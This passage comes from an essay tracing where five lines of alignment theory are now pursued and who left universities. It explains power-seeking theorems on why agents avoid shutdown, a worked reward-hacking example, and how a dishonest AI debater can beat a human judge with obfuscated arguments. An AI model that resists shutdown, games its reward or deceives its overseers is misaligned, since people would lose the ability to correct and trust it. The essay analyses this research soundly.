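In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field afterwards, as expected, but people who had never worked with them published noticeably more. Many of these people were outsiders who drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

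The economists concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. Outsiders were slower to enter a field where the leader's former collaborators still controlled funding and journals, or where the field was closely knit.

This is the best evidence that departures could help a field. A handful of people have shaped alignment theory, and once they leave, someone from another tradition might approach its problems differently. But biomedical research has thousands of funded laboratories whose heads can move into a neighbouring subject. Far fewer researchers in fields close to alignment theory have both a permanent post and an interest in its questions.

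A theorist who joins a frontier lab can still publish, review other people's work and hire their students, and may have more influence there than at a university. Chan and Casper both thought that people hoping for jobs at the labs were already adjusting their research. If so, a leader's move to a company might draw newcomers towards the company's topics instead of giving outsiders room for new ones.

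### Applying the figures to alignment

Many of the theorists in the case histories would not appear in the payroll sample. Aaronson has published mainly on quantum computing and Levinstein on philosophy, so neither would count as an AI researcher. Ngo left a British university and Tsimerman a Canadian one, but the records cover only jobs in the United States. The sample is a better guide to people such as Bowman, who was an established language model researcher before he moved.

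These records also group nonprofits with companies, so a move from Berkeley to ARC counts the same as a move to Google, although ARC has no product to protect and a theorist there may publish as freely as before. The 65% fall is an average over all employers outside universities, and most of the people included in it probably worked for ordinary companies.

The payroll data also end in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded and a year before ChatGPT was released. Companies have since competed harder for researchers, and unusually many professors left in 2026, so exit rates are probably higher now.

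Even so, the old rates give alignment a baseline it has lacked. If university alignment groups lost people as fast as the rest of AI did in 2021, the 131 full-time equivalents on McAleese's list would shrink by four or five a year, not counting new arrivals. At the rate for people under 40, they would shrink by eight or nine. Losses of that size would not need an explanation specific to alignment, but losses of twenty a year would suggest that alignment researchers were leaving unusually fast.

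The publication figures are harder to apply to alignment researchers, who often publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A theorist might write two conference papers a year at a university, then join a nonprofit and post the same number of results online. A study that counted only conference papers would record a 100% fall in publications, although anyone could still read the results.

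The posts would still lack peer review, however, and a student who co-wrote them would have less to show a university hiring committee.

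## Where particular lines of alignment theory are now pursued

Researchers who study scientists' careers count papers but don't record which questions they address. Tracing a single theory from its first statement to its latest papers can show whether anyone at a university still works on it and whether students still learn it.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is about choosing well when someone else can predict the choice. An AI system could easily be in that position, because a company can run many copies of it or test one copy before releasing another. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory at MIRI in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

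Philosophers already had two main decision theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it would cause. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the agent as following a decision procedure and recommends the output of that procedure that would lead to the best result. Anyone who predicts or copies the procedure will respond to the same output.

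In 2017, MIRI announced a paper by Soares and Levinstein, the Illinois decision theorist (*New paper*, 2017). *The Journal of Philosophy* published it as *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

In the problem that gives the paper its name, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow, and you will die if you are in the same city as him. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Death chose his city yesterday by perfectly predicting yours, and he cannot change it.

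Let p be your probability that you will stay, which is also your probability that Death is in Damascus. Causal theory treats his location as fixed, so staying is worth $1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth $(1,000p − 1). If p is 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. But once you lean towards fleeing, you should expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. The two values are equal when p = 0.5005.

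On one leading version of causal decision theory, you then stay just over half the time and flee otherwise. Death foresees this too, so you die either way and have often paid $1 for nothing. Under FDT, you stay, because the output "stay" puts you and Death in Damascus, which is worth $0, while the output "flee" puts you both in Aleppo, which is worth −$1.

In a variation, fleeing is free, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Under causal decision theory, buying the coin is worth $499, but at least one of the two cities always looks worth $500 or more, so you refuse the coin and die. Under FDT, each city is worth $0 and the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so you buy it and have an even chance of living.

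Evidential theory gives the same answers here, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* also describes a blackmail case where it differs from FDT. An honest predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if you have no termites and will pay, or have termites and won't pay. Evidential theory recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose an average of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for people who would refuse.

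Yudkowsky and Soares also sent their own paper to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. A referee explained why in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The referee thought the paper made a significant point but fell short on clarity, coherent argument and its treatment of earlier work. The referee also rejected the theory itself, arguing that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, even if people who would refuse receive fewer threats.

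Another problem is that FDT requires reasoning about what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. Levinstein and Soares admit that they have no full theory of such impossible suppositions. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek points out that most people do not know exactly what procedure they follow, so they can suppose without contradiction that they follow another. The difficulty remains for an AI system that knows its own code, though Kocurek thinks it can be solved. Kocurek, who works at the University of California, San Diego, and prefers causal decision theory, has therefore done some of the work that FDT's supporters left unfinished.

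Few academics seem to accept FDT. A hostile forum post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, says that no academic decision theorists do. The post counted Levinstein as one until its author corrected it.

Researchers are still publishing on these problems. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls FDT an interesting alternative but defends causal decision theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares how well off different theories leave the agents who follow them. It proves that causal theory beats evidential theory and that a third theory, PDT, does best of all, provided that agents have accurate models and their theory affects their payoff only through their actions.

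Other researchers have turned the puzzles into experiments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning agents on Newcomb's problem. One box always holds $1, and a second holds $10 only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the $1 behind. With these payoffs, leaving the $1 is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) asks language models similar questions and measures how often two models give the same answer.

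Students can enter the subject through experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists a master's student at the University of Latvia who builds tests of how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems.

### Theorems about seeking power

Alex Turner's theorems concern the idea behind the shutdown problem, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, advised by Prasad Tadepalli, when Filan (2021) interviewed him about the work.

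Turner first had to define power. According to *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, the power of a situation is roughly how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states. In one it is switched off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. The highest reward falls on the "off" state in 6 of them and on another state in 18, so a perfect agent avoids shutdown for three-quarters of these goals. With 99 states available to an agent that stays on, the share would be 99%.

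The same example shows the difference in power. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off gets 0.5 on average, while one that can choose the best of three states gets 0.75.

In his thesis, Turner (2022) proved that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. He then extended the theorems beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions.

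In this argument, "most" means most orders of the shuffled rewards, with every order weighted equally, but developers try to make some goals much more likely than others. A theorem about all possible goals cannot be used to predict which goal a particular training method will produce. Thorstad has raised this kind of objection, first in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and again in his 2026 work on the shutdown problem.

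Turner finished his doctorate at Oregon State and later worked at Google DeepMind, which he has since left. His papers from 2023 and 2024, listed in *Alexander Matt Turner*, include several on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity. According to MATS's *Alex Turner*, newcomers in his MATS streams worked on steering and related methods, so he continued to train people, but in experimental work.

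This line of research has faded mainly because Turner had proved what he set out to prove and moved on to studying trained models. A professor could have made the same choice. How far the theorems apply to real systems is still disputed, and philosophers can study that question without a frontier lab's computers.

### Reward learning and reward hacking

Developers often train an AI system to maximise a reward, which is a score for what it does. The system may have to learn that reward from people's choices, as in OpenAI's backflip experiment. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse proposes to give this practice a mature theoretical foundation. One of his questions is whether a reward added up over time is the right way to express a goal.

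A learned reward can be almost entirely correct and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a chatbot can give 1,000 kinds of answer, with true values from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward is exactly right for 999 of them but gives one worthless kind a score of 1, so its average error is 0.001. A chatbot trained to maximise the score will give only the worthless kind of answer, although one worth 0.5 was available, which researchers call reward hacking.

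The chatbot's regret is 0.5, the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have done. Skalse and five co-authors showed in a 2025 conference paper that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

Another difficulty in learning from people's choices is that people may discount the future unevenly. Someone might prefer $10 today to $12 next week, but $12 in 53 weeks to $10 in 52. A system that assumes people discount each week of delay by the same proportion would predict the second choice wrongly from the first. Skalse and Alessandro Abate published a paper in 2025 on what a system can and cannot infer about such people.

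Joar Skalse, a researcher behind this work, completed a doctorate at Oxford under Abate in 2025, ran a start-up in 2025–26, and is now a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety at King's College London, according to the university's page *Joar Skalse*. This was an unusually quick return to academia, since most AI researchers in the payroll study who moved to industry were still there five years later.

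Judging by the publications, Skalse was probably also helping to train others while still a student. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Skalse first of four authors on the 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. ML Anthology's entry *Skalse, Joar Max Viktor* lists the same name last on three six-author papers from 2024 and 2025. In machine learning, the last author has often supervised the project.

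Work on the subject also continues at Oxford. According to the university's page about him, Peter Tisnikar is a postdoctoral researcher there who works on inverse reinforcement learning for aligning AI with human values. But he and Skalse both hold temporary posts, and a postdoc usually cannot be a doctoral student's main supervisor.

### Debate between AI systems

Bowman's group at NYU tested debate, a method of supervision in which two AIs argue for different answers before a human judge. Its proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

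For example, suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one. The first AI states the total and the subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The second AI picks a half whose subtotal is wrong, and the first must divide that half the same way. After 20 rounds, one number is left, and the judge checks it.

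Complexity theory generalizes the idea. A judge with limited time can settle any problem in NP by checking a proof from one untrusted adviser. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Geoffrey Irving's debate proposal was one of three similar proposals that circulated around 2018, according to *What just happened?*. Irving was then at OpenAI, where he hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people in place of the AIs.

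In an interview recorded on 29 June for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving told Reed (2026) that Barnes's debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules, then found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater might say that something was wrong, but the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it.

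Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and one is false. A judge who checks one step at random will miss the mistake 99% of the time. A sound argument passes the same check every time, so the judge can barely tell the two arguments apart. In the sum example, by contrast, the honest AI always knew which half to pick. Irving said researchers still have no good solution to this problem of obfuscated arguments. Shah and Farquhar's team at DeepMind has also worked on the theory.

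Experiments on current models cannot settle whether debate would work for much stronger ones. In Irving's experience, models can sustain adversarial arguments for only a couple of turns, while people can keep arguing for hours. He therefore wants theorists to describe stronger debaters mathematically and to look for obstacles in advance.

Irving spent eight years in industry, according to TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, and then joined the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, a view he now calls a "bad take". He thinks companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

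Debate theory started at a company, so universities did not lose it through Irving's moves. They did lose some of the experimental work when Bowman's group at NYU closed. *What just happened?* describes OpenAI's turn to engineering, which may have hurt the theory but was unrelated to departures from universities.

### Singular learning theory

Much of classical statistics assumes that a single setting of a model's parameters fits the data best. That assumption fails for neural networks, because many different settings produce the same behaviour. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study the shape of the set of good settings.

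Two small models, each with two parameters, a and b, that range from −1 to 1, show why the shape matters. The first model's error is a² + b², which is zero only if both parameters are zero. The second model's error is (ab)², which is zero if either parameter is zero. With parameters picked uniformly at random, the error is below 0.0001 about 0.008% of the time in the first model and 5.6% of the time in the second. Settings this good are about 700 times as common in the second model, although both models have two parameters.

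The theory summarises this with a number called the learning coefficient, which is lower when good settings take up more room. An ideal statistical learner with n training examples favours the solution for which

n × error + coefficient × ln n

is lowest. In the illustration below, a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and a complex one has an error of 0.05 and a coefficient of 20.

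| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 97 | Simple |
| 1,000 | 135 | 188 | Simple |
| 2,000 | 238 | 252 | Simple |
| 3,000 | 340 | 310 | Complex |

The learner switches abruptly at about 2,300 examples. If real networks acquire abilities or tendencies in similar jumps, developers might learn to detect a harmful one as it forms. The formula describes an ideal learner, but companies train networks differently, so researchers have to test its predictions by experiment. Posts on the Alignment Forum page *Daniel Murfet* report that a series of papers had verified key predictions by the end of 2024, and that some of the methods now worked on models with billions of parameters.

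Daniel Murfet brought singular learning theory into alignment from a university. He was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne when Filan interviewed him for *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies the theory to AI safety, credited him with establishing its research agenda. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he writes that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. He gave up tenure to do so. In 2026 he joined the founding team of Resolution, a new nonprofit.

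Melbourne had been training students in the subject. Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis under Murfet in 2021 on abrupt changes in neural networks, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. He now works on the theory at that institute, and Timaeus provides part of his funding. Timaeus also planned to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at Melbourne in late 2024.

At least one person has moved from Timaeus to a university. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a Melbourne graduate, worked at Timaeus and began a doctorate at Oxford in 2024, according to the University of Oxford. He, Carroll and Murfet wrote a 2025 paper with others on how language models develop in stages.

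Among the five lines, this is the clearest case of a university losing a supervisor of alignment theory. Murfet had a permanent post and had supervised at least one student on the subject. Murfet still works on it elsewhere, and ML Anthology's *Murfet, Daniel* page lists a 2026 paper with four co-authors.

### A nonprofit for experienced theorists

Irving and Murfet now work together at Resolution, which combines researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team. Irving leads its research. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. Even 40 would be more than three times the 12 at active theory organisations, by McAleese's labels.

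Resolution's founders want to use different kinds of theory to correct one another. For example, learning theory could show whether a training process will ever reach the honest play that debate requires. Singular learning theory might identify when to intervene in training, but not which behaviour to aim for, and debate might help with that. The founders also plan to use AI agents for much of the mathematics and experimentation.

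Resolution does not currently plan to hire or develop people who still need substantial mentorship, and it admits that this may harm opportunities for younger researchers. It has asked for ideas, such as posts similar to postdoctoral fellowships, and says it is talking to organisations that focus on training. It will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be dangerous. Doctoral students elsewhere could therefore read its theorems but would have less chance to learn from its researchers.

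### Grants and game theory bring academics in

Other money has gone to universities. In 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund open to researchers who had never worked on alignment. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The fund chose 60 projects, about one application in thirteen, and had £27 million to support them.

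Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists complexity theory, information theory and cryptography among the fund's priorities. Professors in these fields can take part without leaving their posts and can bring their own students.

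OpenAI, which also hires academics, gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) of the £27 million and said it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier labs. At that exchange rate, the total is about $36 million, enough for 72 five-year doctorates at the illustrative cost of $100,000 a year. MIRI's spending from 2019 to 2023 would have paid for 54. The grants will fund far fewer than 72 students, because they also pay for computing and senior researchers, and some go to nonprofits such as Bengio's LawZero.

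Whether the newcomers stay may depend on later funding. UK AISI first promised another round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program that year as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The project also offered grantees advice from AISI's alignment team, some of whose members have since joined Resolution.

Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon came to alignment through game theory. Among other things, it studies games between computer programs that can simulate each other before choosing. If two programs each simulate the other and copy its choice, neither ever finishes, because each simulation contains another. If each program instead cooperates immediately 10% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its choice, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average, and both programs cooperate.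 The problem is close to the question in functional decision theory (FDT) of how an agent should act towards its own copy, but this approach does not require accepting FDT.

Caspar Oesterheld completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and was assistant director of Conitzer's lab. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, he now works at Redwood Research on how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify. ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar* lists three 2025 papers he wrote with Conitzer. One of them, also written with Stuart Russell, is about machines that help a person without seeing everything the person sees, a situation the later off-switch papers also cover.

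The lab has also taught people from elsewhere, including Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, whose own page says he was a visiting scholar at the lab. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds his doctorate. The university lost an experienced researcher when Oesterheld moved, but Conitzer's name on the 2025 papers suggests that this line of research did not depend on Oesterheld alone.

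### Why a line fades

A line of theory can disappear from a university because its author left, because the author had finished it, or because people became more interested in experiments on language models. The author's next work helps to distinguish these causes. If the author continues the theory elsewhere, the university lost it because they left, but an author who changes subject might have done so in any job.

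| Line | Where it began | Main move | Work in 2025–26 | Student training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional decision theory | MIRI | Levinstein, its main academic co-author, went to Anthropic | Philosophers' criticism and tests of AI models | Little in the theory; some in experiments |
| Power-seeking theorems | Oregon State | Turner graduated and turned to experiments | Mostly philosophical criticism | No clear successor |
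| Reward learning | Several universities, including Oxford | Skalse left for a start-up and returned | Postdoctoral research in London and Oxford | Continues, but under few permanent supervisors |
| Debate | OpenAI | Irving went to DeepMind, government and Resolution | DeepMind and Resolution | Mostly outside universities |
| Singular learning theory | Melbourne, for its use in alignment | Murfet went to Timaeus and Resolution | Nonprofits, with some academic links | Lost its main supervisor at Melbourne |

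By that test, singular learning theory is the only line in which university research clearly shrank because a researcher left. Levinstein's move may also have weakened FDT's place in philosophy, but few philosophers had accepted the theory before he left. Reward learning is evidence against a general decline, since Skalse returned and other researchers had kept publishing.

These five lines are not a random sample. They are well known and have authors whose careers are easy to trace, while a theory abandoned when an unknown student left a doctorate would be unlikely to be included. They also exclude most work by academics who never use the word "alignment". Even if they were a random sample, one clear loss among five would be compatible with a true share of lines lost anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

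The lines also share people. Skalse and Oesterheld co-wrote a 2021 paper on how learning agents behave in Newcomb-like problems, and Resolution now employs leading researchers in both debate and singular learning theory. If Resolution ran out of money, work on two of the five lines would be set back at the same time.

Publications also lag behind departures. A doctoral student who started with Murfet in 2024 might still be publishing on singular learning theory in 2028, three years after Murfet left Melbourne. The publication record will never show the students who would have started with him in 2025 or later.
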